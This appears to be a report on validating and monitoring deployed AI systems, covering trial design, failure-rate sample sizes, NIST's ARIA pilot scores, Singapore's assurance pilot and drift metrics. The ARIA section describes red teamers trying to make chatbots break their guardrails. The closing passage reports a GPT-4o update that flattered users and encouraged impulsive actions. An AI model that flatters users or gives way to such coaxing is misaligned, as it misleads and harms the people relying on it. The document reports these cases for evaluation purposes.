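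When random assignment isn't possible, evaluators can use a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that formed in some other way. A district might introduce the chatbot in four schools in September and in the other four in January, and compare the two groups during the autumn. The main danger is that enthusiastic schools will volunteer to go first, and they may have better results with any new tool, even a bad one.

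The hospital with the triage program has a similar problem. If it compares waiting times in January, before the program arrived, with waiting times in June, it will credit the program with shorter waits caused by the end of the flu season. Switching the program on and off in randomly chosen weeks would make the comparison fairer. Nurses might carry habits over from one week to the next, though, which would probably make the program's effect look smaller than it is.

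### People who don't use the system

A trial that recruits only willing users will miss some of the people the system affects. Teachers who refuse to use the chatbot may still have to correct quizzes that colleagues made with it. Schwartz and colleagues recommend oversampling such people, which means making them a larger share of the sample than they are of the population. They also suggest giving non-users' answers extra weight in the analysis.

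That combination can count the same people twice. Suppose 40 of a district's 200 teachers never use the chatbot, and the trial recruits 25 of them along with 25 users. Fifteen of the non-users (60%) say that the chatbot has made their work harder, as do five of the users (20%). The raw figure for the whole sample is 20 out of 50, or 40%. But non-users make up half the sample and only a fifth of the staff, so the estimate for the whole district is

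0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

Doubling the non-users' weight would have given 47%. Oversampling a small group is still useful because it makes the estimates for that group more precise, but evaluators normally have to reduce the group's weight afterwards. Extra weight is right when too few non-users took part. A district could also decide that the burden on non-users should count for more than their share of the population, but it should state that as a value judgement and report the 28% as well.

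Teachers who try the chatbot and give up are easy to lose from the data. If the evaluators drop them, the results describe only the people the chatbot suited. The evaluators should keep them in their originally assigned group and treat the number who gave up as a finding.

### Situations too dangerous to stage

When testing the real situation would be dangerous or unethical, evaluators use proxy scenarios, which are safer but keep the features they consider important. A hospital couldn't leave an urgent patient in the waiting room to see whether a nurse overrules the program, but it could hire actors to play patients, or give nurses written cases along with the program's mark. Schwartz and Waters give the example of severe emotional dependence on an AI system, which researchers can't ethically induce for a study.

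Another option is to run the program in the background on real cases without showing staff its output, as researchers did with Epic's first sepsis model. This exposes no patient to a bad recommendation, but it can't show how nurses respond to the output, which was one of the main reasons for holding a trial.

Schwartz and Waters warn against proxies that nobody has checked against what they stand in for. In their example, a system passes a safety filter, and evaluators may take that as proof that it behaves safely in use. The hospital could partly check its proxy by comparing how often nurses overrule the program for actors and for real patients with minor complaints. If nurses overrule it far more often for actors, evaluators have little reason to trust the results from the dangerous scenarios.

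### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the school also wants to show that fewer than 1% of finished quizzes mark a wrong answer as right. It collects *n* quizzes from ordinary use and has a subject expert check each one. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% and the quizzes were independent of one another, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.99ⁿ. The school wants enough quizzes that a clean result would be unlikely, with a chance of at most 5%, if the rate were 1% or higher:

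0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

It therefore needs 299 quizzes without a failure. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", gives nearly the same answer. Under this rule, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

If the school is willing to accept one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 473. Allowing two failures raises it to 628.

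Allowing a failure costs more checking but is fairer to a good system, as the chance of passing each plan shows.

| True failure rate | Passes with no failures in 299 | Passes with at most one failure in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 5% | 5% |
| **0.5%** | 22% | 32% |
| **0.1%** | 74% | 92% |

A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still usually fail the trial under either plan. Only a system far better than the requirement is likely to pass, so a failed trial of this size isn't strong evidence that the true rate is above 1%.

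The school also has to choose one plan before it starts. Suppose it plans to check 299 quizzes, finds one failure, and then continues to 473 under the second plan. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of passing a chatbot whose true failure rate is 1%. Switching from the first to the second raises that chance to about 7.6%, because the chatbot gets a second opportunity to pass.

To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each of four subjects, the school would need 299 quizzes with no failures per subject, or 1,196 in all. If it tested only the overall rate, it could truthfully report a rate below 1% even if most of the failures occurred in history classes.

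### Why ordinary use breaks the calculation

The figure of 299 assumes that quiz results are independent, so one result doesn't help predict the next. In real schools, each teacher makes many quizzes and tends to make them the same way. Suppose 95% of teachers use the chatbot in a way that never leads to a failure, and the other 5% paste its answers into the key without reading them, so that a fifth of their quizzes fail. The overall failure rate is then 1%.

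If the school checks one quiz from each of 299 teachers, it has a 5% chance of finding no failures, as the formula says. Most schools would instead ask for ten quizzes each from 30 teachers, which gives 300. The chance that any one teacher's ten quizzes are all clean is

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.955

and the chance that all 30 teachers have a clean record is 0.955³⁰, or about 25%. The school has checked as many quizzes but is five times as likely to miss the problem, mainly because there may be no careless teachers among the 30. It would need 66 teachers with ten quizzes each, or 660 quizzes, to bring the chance back below 5%.

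With real data, the school can't know in advance how careless the careless teachers are, so it can't calculate the right number exactly. In practice, it should recruit more people and take fewer quizzes from each.

Teachers also influence one another. If one of them shares a prompt, a flaw in it will appear in everybody's quizzes. If the supplier updates the model halfway through the trial, the first 150 quizzes and the last 150 come from different systems. The chatbot may always do badly on a topic such as the causes of the First World War, and every history teacher might reach that topic in the same month.

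An evaluator can restore independence by running the chatbot 299 times from a script, but repeating one prompt would not test the other ways teachers phrase the request. It would give a good measure only of the model's randomness, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. Schwartz and Waters point out that the two kinds of variation compound each other in use, because each person asks differently and the model then responds with some randomness. Evaluators therefore need to sample both kinds of variation.

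### A shared test environment

Few schools could recruit 66 teachers for one trial, let alone 299. Schwartz and Waters propose that FRAME recruit the participants instead and run trials for many organisations. In its "testing sandbox", panels of remote participants, eventually thousands of people, would work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. A script would run the same tasks without people, to show how the systems perform under controlled conditions.

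Participants would describe what they did, including when they got confused or gave up. The sandbox software would record how many steps they took, whether they overrode the system's advice and whether they went back to their old way of working. Human-written rubrics and a language model judge would both be used to classify the results from people and from scripts. Schwartz and Waters intend the model's judgements as a baseline for comparison, not as the truth.

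Schwartz and Waters illustrate this with a transport company that wants to know which parts of routing, handling exceptions and notifying customers it can automate. If the script and the panel produce similar results on routing but very different results on exceptions, the company would have reason to keep a dispatcher involved in exceptions. A "metrics hub" would then publish indicators in six groups, from how much people use a system to its effects on culture. They have deliberately left the exact formulas open for now.

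To protect private data, FRAME would recreate a workplace in the sandbox and recruit suitable people for it, such as qualified nurses. This is practical, but it weakens the result as validation because a nurse at home with invented patients has no queue, no colleague to ask and no disruptions at the desk. Such a trial could show that the triage program confuses nurses in general, but the hospital would still need a local trial to find out whether its own patients see a doctor sooner.

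NIST (2026) has launched a different kind of shared testbed, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), now in its initial phase. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data the developers have never seen, which reduces the risk that the models were trained on the answers. NIST's published plan is to measure how models perform on tasks and datasets, so AITE and FRAME would measure different things about the same product.

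### What it costs, and whether simulated users could help

Schwartz and colleagues concede that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than automated testing. Organisations need experts from several disciplines, protocols for research on human subjects, and enough "organizational maturity" to keep the work going, which many teams may be unable to manage alone. The admission is fair, but the work on CIRCLE was part of FRAME, and Schwartz works for the company that manages FRAME. According to Schwartz and Waters, the sponsors who pay for FRAME's trials have no say over methods, analysis or publication.

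They give no prices, but the medical chatbot trial paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. That excludes the work of the seven doctors who prepared the scenarios and the researchers' time, which surely cost far more. Trials with specialists would also cost more per person, because most nurses, for example, would expect more than £2.25 for an hour of their time.

Delay may be a bigger problem than money. Much stronger models had appeared by the time the medical trial's results came out. A school that spends a year on a careful trial may get good evidence about a product its supplier has since replaced. An automated test can be rerun on the day of an update. It can also cover dangerous scenarios without exposing anyone to them, and rule out a poor system before teachers spend five weeks on it.

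Simulated users, usually language models that play a person, could make automated tests more realistic at little extra cost. Schwartz and colleagues list validated simulators as future work. Schwartz and Waters hope to build "digital twins", simulations of users and their surroundings that evaluators adjust to match records of what real participants did.

In the medical trial, simulated patients did not reliably predict what real people did. Running more simulations can't correct this. Ten thousand simulated quizzes without a failure would put the failure rate for simulated teachers below 0.03%, but would not establish the rate for real teachers.

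Better simulators may well be possible, because that trial used a simple one and language models have improved a great deal since. The school could test a simulator by fitting it to the behaviour of 30 teachers and checking whether it predicts which errors the other ten miss. If it does, the school could use it to screen small updates and reserve human trials for major ones. A digital twin would be particularly weak on major updates, because its data would come from people using the old version. Teachers who find that a new chatbot is nearly always right may stop checking it, but a simulation based on last year's data, when they were more suspicious, would still show them looking for mistakes.

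## What have validation exercises found?

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme has tested the same chatbots with both scripts and people. Five organisations submitted seven chatbots to its pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). NIST published some of the scores in enough detail for readers to recalculate them, and a chatbot's overall score depends a good deal on how the evaluators averaged the answers.

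### Three tasks and three kinds of testing

Each developer built a chatbot for one or more of three tasks. NIST chose the tasks as harmless substitutes for risks that would be hard to test directly.

| Task | What the chatbot does | Example of a failure | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TV Spoilers** | Discusses a series without giving away the plot | Reveals how the series ends | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
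| **Meal Planner** | Plans food around the user's diet | Suggests a recipe containing something the user is allergic to | Systems that serve some groups worse than others |
| **Pathfinder** | Helps plan a journey | Confidently describes a landmark that doesn't exist | False statements made with confidence |

For model testing, a script sent the chatbots three fixed prompts about television (all on the sitcom *Friends*), eight about food and five about travel. For red teaming, people tried to make the chatbots break their rules, for example by getting one to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. For field testing, people chatted about any topic they liked, then used the chatbot for the task until they felt they had what they needed. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire.

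Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, expected hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once ARIA was fully running. The pilot was far smaller. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, calculated scores for three of the pilot's chatbots from questionnaires completed by 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

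### How often did the chatbots break the rules?

Seven annotators read 508 conversations and made 1,582 annotations. Of these, 964 were about risk, 391 about whether the answers were useful and up to date, 100 about the chatbot's style, 65 about the quality of the content, and 62 about how the conversation went.

The most important risk question was whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail, a rule about what it may tell the user. NIST reports the annotators' answers before and after calibration, in which annotators normally compare their judgements and agree on how to apply a rule.

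| Did the chatbot violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 185 | 49 |
| **No** | 445 | 218 |
| **Unable to determine** | 111 | – |
| **Question not reached** | 223 | – |

The annotators skipped the question 223 times because of their answer to an earlier one. Before calibration, 29% of the 630 definite answers were "yes", compared with 18% of 267 after calibration. The 29% would have been 25% if the annotators had answered "no" in all 111 undecided cases, and 40% if they had answered "yes" in all of them.

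The number of definite answers also fell by more than half, so part of the change may come from which conversations remained, rather than from calibration correcting annotators who had been too harsh. The totals don't show how many individual verdicts changed. Trained people couldn't decide in 15% of the cases they tried, which shows that the rule was hard to apply.

The 18% rate is also not what an ordinary user would encounter, because many of the conversations came from people who were trying to cause violations. In addition, "yes" covers two opposite faults. A TV chatbot violates its guardrail both when it gives away an ending and when it refuses to name the other shows an actor has appeared in. Making the chatbot more cautious would fix the first fault but worsen the second.

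### How the answers become one score

NIST combines annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Evaluators convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk, and arrange the answers in what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree, in which each node summarises the nodes below it. In the pilot, the top of the tree was a single score for "validity and reliability" risk.

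Greenberg and colleagues list the summary methods as means, with medians for field testing and a maximum at the top. The published figures fit a slightly narrower rule, in which only the field testers' questionnaires get a median and the annotators' scores are means throughout:

1. For each kind of testing, combine the annotators' scores on separate questions into one score, using the mean.
2. Combine the testers' questionnaire scores in the same way, using the mean for red teamers and the median for field testers. (Model testing has no questionnaire because a script did the talking.)
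3. Take the mean of the annotators' score and the testers' score.
4. Take the highest of the results for model testing, red teaming and field testing.

Application B, which handled TV spoilers, shows how much step 2 matters. Its field testers' answers came out as follows.

| What the field testers rated | Risk score |
|---|---|
| **Unhelpful** | 5.00 |
| **Inaccurate** | 1.67 |
| **Incomplete** | 5.00 |
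| **Dissatisfying** | 5.00 |
| **Revealed spoilers** | 0.00 |

The median of these five numbers is 5.00. The annotators' score for field testing was 3.58, so its combined score is (3.58 + 5.00) / 2 = 4.29. Model testing scored 2.29 and red teaming 3.55. The overall score is the highest of the three, 4.29.

If the evaluators had used a mean in step 2 instead, the testers' score would have been 3.33 and the field-testing score 3.46. Red teaming would then have had the highest score, and the overall score would have fallen to 3.55. From the same answers, a developer would have concluded that hostile users, rather than ordinary ones, were the main problem.

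The median also doesn't show how well the chatbot did at its whole purpose, which was to avoid revealing spoilers. Field testers gave it the best possible score for this, but the median would still have been 5.00 if they had given it the worst possible score of 10.

A median works well for combining 19 people's answers to one question, because one extreme answer can't dominate the result. It works poorly for combining different questions, since it can discard the one the user cares about. The score of 5.00 may also not be very bad. The testers answered those questions on a seven-point scale, and if the evaluators converted it evenly, 5.00 is the neutral midpoint. Greenberg and colleagues read the score as possibly suggesting dissatisfaction, but it could also reflect indifference.

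### When the kinds of testing disagree

The maximum in step 4 has the largest effect on Application C, a meal planner, which scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Its overall score is therefore 6.30. Averaging the three scores would have given 4.16, and field testing alone would have given 2.80.

Using the maximum risk score across the three kinds of testing prevents strong results in two from canceling a serious problem in the third. But the maximum can also reflect a score that is high by chance, which is more likely with small samples. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high model-testing scores for this application come from small samples.

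The paper offers three possible reasons for the gap. Field testers may have missed faults that annotators spotted, the chatbot may perform poorly on automated prompts sent one at a time, or those prompts may not resemble what people ask a meal planner.

The published scores can be used to check the first of these. Annotators answered five of the same questions about both kinds of conversation, and their mean score was 6.30 for the scripted conversations and 2.84 for the ones with field testers. The gap is just as wide when only annotators are judging, so it can't be mainly due to what the field testers failed to see.

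The prompts are a more likely cause. All eight concern hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one includes the request "the more raw, the better". Some begin with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", which make sense only as part of a longer conversation. A chatbot that received such a prompt on its own could easily give a confused reply. If that happened, the 6.30 was due more to the script than to the meal planner.

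The annotators found one fault, out-of-date information, that field testers may have been badly placed to notice, because someone planning dinner has little reason to check whether the advice is current. The annotators scored it at 5.12 in the field conversations, well above anything the testers complained about.

NIST warns that the applications' scores cannot be meaningfully compared, because each chatbot did a different task. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates, and Greenberg and colleagues think measurement trees are better suited for now to describing one system than to ranking several.

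Annotators' scores for superfluous information raise doubts about the index itself. They were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in the three field tests, and 4.69 in all three rounds of red teaming. It would be surprising if three chatbots built on different models and doing different tasks padded their answers to the same degree. Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content among the risks that recurred across applications, but such uniform scores may reflect how the annotators worked, or how the evaluators processed a small number of annotations. The item still counts as much as any other in the annotators' mean. Without it, their field score for Application B would fall from 3.58 to about 2.9.

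### Did the pilot validate anything?

For the pilot, NIST defined validity as "the degree to which application output met the requirements for the intended use". This is narrower than the usual sense of validation because it covers only what the chatbot produced. A meal planner could score well even if nobody cooked the meals. The questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the show, but stated intentions are only weak evidence of what people will do.

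Much of the pilot was closer to verification. NIST wrote "test packets" that set out what the chatbots were allowed to release, and developers built their chatbots to match. Scripted prompts and red teaming were then used to measure whether the chatbots met NIST's specification. Field testing was closer to validation because testers had their own diets, favourite series and travel plans in mind. However, Schwartz and colleagues described the planned conditions as "pseudo-real world".

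The pilot arguably validated the chatbots for modest purposes, since people do want to avoid spoilers and someone who can't eat gluten does need recipes without it. But 19 field testers are too few to establish much about a rare, serious failure such as an allergic reaction, and nobody had decided beforehand what score would be good enough. Greenberg and colleagues describe 2.88 as a low risk, and 4.29 and 6.30 as moderate, but they don't tie these labels to a decision about using the product.

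NIST was more interested in what the tasks represented. According to the evaluation plan, a proxy task can remove the dangerous content and keep the actions people take to get it. Coaxing a chatbot into revealing the ending of a television show may well resemble coaxing it into revealing somebody's address. But the proxy could overstate the real risk, because developers train models specifically to protect personal data and few would do the same for television plots. It could also understate the risk, because a thief will try harder than a paid tester.

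NIST could test the proxy by giving the same chatbots fictional customer records and checking whether the chatbots that leak spoilers also leak addresses. Until someone runs a test like this, a good result on TV Spoilers supports only claims about how chatbots handle spoilers.

The index, CoRIx, also needs formal validation, which Greenberg and colleagues list as future work. NIST matched its questions to the concept of validity only after testing had finished, and plans to do this while designing future evaluations. Greenberg and colleagues also want to add estimates of uncertainty and consider weighting the answers, so that evaluators could make important questions, such as the one about spoilers, count for more.

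NIST presented ARIA as research and ruled out using it for certification or oversight, so these gaps are less damaging than they would be in a product approval. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, warns that a single number is often not enough to describe performance. The pilot supports this. Developers could act on results from the lower branches of the tree, such as a finding that a chatbot's replies sounded unnatural, whereas the figure at the top depended heavily on the choice between a mean and a median. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning similar evaluations.

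### Singapore tests products already in use

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched a pilot that tested real products instead of proxies. It brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Of the 17 applications, nine were fully in production, seven were in limited use and one was still in testing. They included an airport's virtual concierge, a bank's email generator and a hospital tool for summarising medical reports.

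The foundation required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. It did not seek access to the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and insurers, some of them anonymously. As a result, the pilot's findings are about how to test and do not show how many of the 17 applications worked.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that choosing what to test was harder than running tests and computing numbers, which it calls "the easy part". The risks depended on the setting. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. The makers of a scam checker worried that criminals would trick it into labelling a fraudulent message as genuine. Most deployers cared about accuracy, and many also had to satisfy industry rules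 that predated the use of AI.

Standard benchmarks were therefore of limited use. Testers used them for only five of the 17 applications, mostly to test for general risks such as toxic content. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a case study of a health chatbot, reports that fixed or universal test sets could not capture how dynamic and context-specific a deployed application is.

Few deployers had suitable data, however, so the testers had to create it. One firm took 100 typical queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant, removed some values and inserted wrong numbers. Another had a language model write questions from the document that a road safety chatbot drew its answers from. This method is quick, but it can produce only questions that the document covers, and drivers may well ask about other things.

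The measurements varied as much as the risks did:

- For the airport's chatbot, testers counted how many of the requests it refused were ones it should have answered.
- For a tool that screens job candidates, they compared the rates at which it favoured candidates of different sexes and races.
- For the bank's email generator, they counted invented and contradictory statements, and also checked reliability by measuring how similar its drafts were when it received the same input twice.
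- For an investment research assistant, they tested the search step separately from the written answer.

The last of these follows one of the pilot's main recommendations, to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. If an assistant gives a wrong answer, the developer needs to know whether it found the wrong document or misread the right one. The hospital tool showed that this advice has limits because, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), an application's design can determine whether testers can see its intermediate steps.

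The hospital also had trouble getting busy medical experts to review each small improvement. Its tester recommended that the tool cite the source of every fact, which speeds up review, and send summaries to a person whenever its confidence was low. Across the pilot, many testers used a second language model to judge the output because people couldn't read enough of it. The foundation accepts this as necessary but wants human experts to calibrate these judges carefully.

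Singapore's pilot came closer to validation than ARIA in one respect, because the organisations that used the applications chose which risks to test, so the tests dealt with real needs. It fell short in another, because the rules called for technical testing and all the foundation's example measurements describe the application itself, not what people did with it. Twelve of the 17 applications had a person in the loop, such as a bank employee who could correct an email before sending it. Counting errors in the drafts doesn't measure how many the employee would catch.

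The AI Verify Foundation continued the work in a permanent programme, which had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Fourtitude returned with a different testing firm, and the two companies concluded that guardrails can't simply be copied from one context to another. Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, as pilot participants had suggested. Several testing firms have expressed interest in accreditation, which would help them sell their services.

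### Results from other exercises

Singapore's government also ran a four-month trial with Google of AI agents that operate a computer by themselves. In one part, the organisers planted inactive pages, filler text and wrong web addresses in government websites, and the agent found them, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026). The agency's summary gives no miss rate or number of false alarms. In another part, agents tested the safety of chatbots on a large scale. The agency calls these agents reliable but "not entirely error free", and gives no error rate.

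In its AI Airlock, the UK's medicines regulator worked with manufacturers of medical AI to test products that existing rules don't handle well. The regulator reported that forty manufacturers applied, it accepted five, and four completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025.

One of them, AutoMedica, makes SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions by first looking up passages in official clinical guidelines. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a test of SmartGuideline on 436 questions. It produced no hallucinations (statements that the model made up), while a baseline model produced 23, or about 5%. By the rule of three, and assuming the questions were independent, SmartGuideline's true rate for questions like these is probably below 0.7%, which is still clearly better than the baseline. However, the test did not involve doctors phrasing questions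 in a hurry or deciding what to do with the replies.

Philips tried using a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports that could serve as test data. People and a language model then judged the reports' quality. The regulator was concerned about circularity, because a model that judges another model's work may share its errors and approve them. Singapore's testers faced the same risk whenever they used a language model as a judge, and adding a third model would not remove it.

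The Airlock result most relevant to validation came from Newton's Tree, a company whose software monitors how medical AI performs in hospitals. Testers reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. The regulator names tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience among the contributing factors. Nobody could have found this by testing the AI alone, because the problem was how people at that site worked with it.

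The comparison between the two hospitals is less certain. If each site supplied 90 of the reports, even a difference between over-reliance rates of 10% and 20% would be hard to distinguish from chance. The Airlock's real-world tests also kept the AI's output out of decisions about patients, so the finding is a warning about how staff might behave and does not show that patients were harmed.

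## How does validation relate to MLOps monitoring?

MLOps, short for "machine learning operations", is the practice of building, releasing and monitoring machine learning systems. Most of the monitoring software that engineers use for this collects data on the model and its inputs, not on what staff do with the output, so it would not have revealed the over-reliance that testers found at one of the Airlock's hospitals. MLOps produces plenty of evidence about whether a system still meets its requirements, but much less about whether it still meets anyone's needs, unless somebody deliberately measures them.

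### What happens at each step

Google Cloud's *MLOps* describes how to automatically test changes, release new versions and retrain models. It applies mainly to predictive systems such as the triage program. Suppose the program's supplier now runs it at several hospitals.

| Step | What the supplier does | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|
| **Data checks** | Rejects records with no temperature or a pulse of 700 | Requirements for the data |
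| **Release gates** | Blocks any new version that marks fewer than 95% of the urgent patients in the agreed records | Requirements |
| **Staged rollout** | Gives the new version to one hospital for two weeks before the others | Requirements, and also needs if the hospital measures waiting times |
| **Logging** | Stores each input, the program's mark, the response time and the version | Usually requirements; needs only if the logs include outcomes |
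| **Alerts** | Messages an engineer when response times or the share of urgent marks change | Usually requirements |
| **Retraining** | Trains the program on newer records and sends it back through the release gates | Neither, because the result is a new version that needs its own evidence |

Hospitals can be more cautious by rolling out a model in stages. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests starting with a silent trial, like the background run of Epic's first sepsis model. Where appropriate, the hospital would then put the model into real use and study its clinical impact, which is the only step that can show whether patients benefit.

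Chatbots go through similar steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released ChatGPT updates at the time. Staff ran fixed tests of skills such as maths and coding, experts tried the model by hand, and safety tests could block the launch. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

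The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operation, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. MLOps tools mostly serve the first two. Human factors, meaning how people and the system work together, made up a larger share of the comments at NIST's workshops than of the research NIST reviewed, which may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

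### Measuring drift

Input drift means the system receives different cases than before, such as more elderly patients. The relation between inputs and correct outputs can also drift, so that the same case now needs a different answer. If a new virus made people with a mild fever deteriorate within hours, their records would look like last year's, but marking them "able to wait" would now be wrong.

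du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give an example from banking that involves both. A bank treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender then checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to every file. The customers are no riskier than before, but three enquiries now indicate less risk than they used to.

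Banks often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). They divide a variable into bins and compare the share of cases in each bin with the share when they built the model:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here *e* is the expected share in a bin, *a* is the actual share, and the sum runs over all the bins. A bin whose share has not changed adds zero, and any other bin adds a positive amount. Suppose the hospital checks its patients' ages.

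| Age | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 40** | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| **40 to 69** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **70 and over** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.063, so the hospital would get no alarm under the rule of thumb in *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI. Under that rule, a value below 0.1 is a very slight change and a value above 0.2 is significant.

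However, the share of patients aged 70 and over has grown by half. If 20% of them are urgent, compared with 5% of younger patients, the urgent share of all patients has risen from 8% to 9.5%. The same doctors now have nearly a fifth more urgent patients. The levels of 0.1 and 0.2 describe how much a distribution has moved and are not based on the harm that a change would do in an emergency department.

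The index can also raise an alarm when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew a batch of records from the same dataset every day for 30 simulated days, so any alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2 and batches of 50 records, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With batches of 150 records, it raised one on about 12 days, and with batches of 200, on fewer than two.

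Small batches cause false alarms because the share of records in each bin varies by chance. With ten bins and no drift, the index for one variable averages roughly (10 − 1)/*n* for a batch of *n* records. For 50 records that is 0.18, which is close to the alarm level, and any of the 14 variables in Singh's dataset could cross it. A hospital with 150 patients a day would do better to check weekly, when it has about 1,050 records.

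Engineers can also make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of tests, but the stricter tests miss some real changes. Singh reports that the correction reduced false alarms substantially, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without it, so the experiment is poor evidence for the correction.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

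Even a real change in inputs may be harmless. On the day of a city marathon, the emergency department might fill with healthy young runners with sprained ankles. Their ages and complaints would look very unusual, but the program could still sort every runner correctly.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often drift detectors raise false alarms and how often they miss real drops in performance, for models that estimate the state of a radio channel. In one comparison, an input drift detector raised an alarm in 43% of the periods when conditions had changed harmlessly, but in only 13% of the periods when the model's performance had severely worsened.

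Across all conditions in the study, the detector raised an alarm in 38% of harmful periods and 31% of harmless ones, so an alarm gave engineers very little information about whether a period was harmful. A monitor that estimated the model's error raised an alarm in 82% of harmful periods and 9% of harmless ones. These figures come from radio equipment and may not carry over to hospitals, but hospitals would probably also do better to monitor errors than unfamiliar inputs wherever errors are measurable.

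Some newer methods follow this principle. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that worsens performance excessively, and tests whether the model's average loss has risen too far above its original level. Other methods need a person to interpret the alarm. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) checks for changes in how well a model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, and it may also raise an alarm when the match improves.

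All these methods can miss harm caused by changes in how people use a system's output. Suppose the school's chatbot makes an error in 10% of quizzes all year. In September, teachers miss a fifth of the errors, so 2% of quizzes reach pupils with a mistake. By June, the teachers trust the chatbot more and miss half the errors, so 5% of quizzes reach pupils with a mistake. The chatbot's accuracy hasn't changed, and the population stability index is zero because the teachers' requests haven't changed either. At NIST's workshops, one participant called this kind of change in users "interpretive drift" and asked how to document it.

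Faults in the supplier's equipment can also cause harm, even when users' requests do not change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Reports from users prompted the investigation.

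### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To measure errors directly, an organisation needs the right answers, called outcome labels, which often arrive late. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank accepts 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next 12 months. It must wait a year to see whether about five of them default. Even then, anything from one to nine defaults would be consistent with a true rate of 5%, so the comparison would expose only a very bad model.

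Banks use the population stability index partly because it is available immediately. But du Pisanie and colleagues point out that it cannot detect causes outside the model. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will accept an offer by phone. A new sales agent may put customers off even if the customers themselves have not changed.

Some labels never arrive. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The hospital may not hear about a patient who was sent home and collapsed in another city. The program can also change the outcome it predicts. If it marks a patient as urgent and prompt treatment prevents any harm, the record may look like that of someone who could have waited. A supplier that retrained the program on such records could teach it to give low priority to the kind of patients it had helped most.

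One partial solution is to combine a few reliable labels with many cheap ones. Suppose a language model reads 10,000 discharge notes and judges that the triage program missed an urgent patient in 6% of them. Doctors read a random 400 of the same notes. They find a missed patient in 28 (7%), whereas the language model found one in only 20 (5%). The hospital can correct the overall figure by the difference:

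6% + (7% − 5%) = 8%

This estimate uses all 10,000 notes without assuming that the language model is right. It is more precise than an estimate from the doctors' sample alone if the model usually agrees with the doctors. But it can't recover cases that the notes don't mention, such as the patient who collapsed elsewhere.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Chatbot companies often use user ratings in place of outcomes because ratings are quick to collect and plentiful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, affirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Results from the fixed tests and the A/B test had generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it. Two days after the rollout finished, the company could see that something was wrong, and it then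 withdrew the update.
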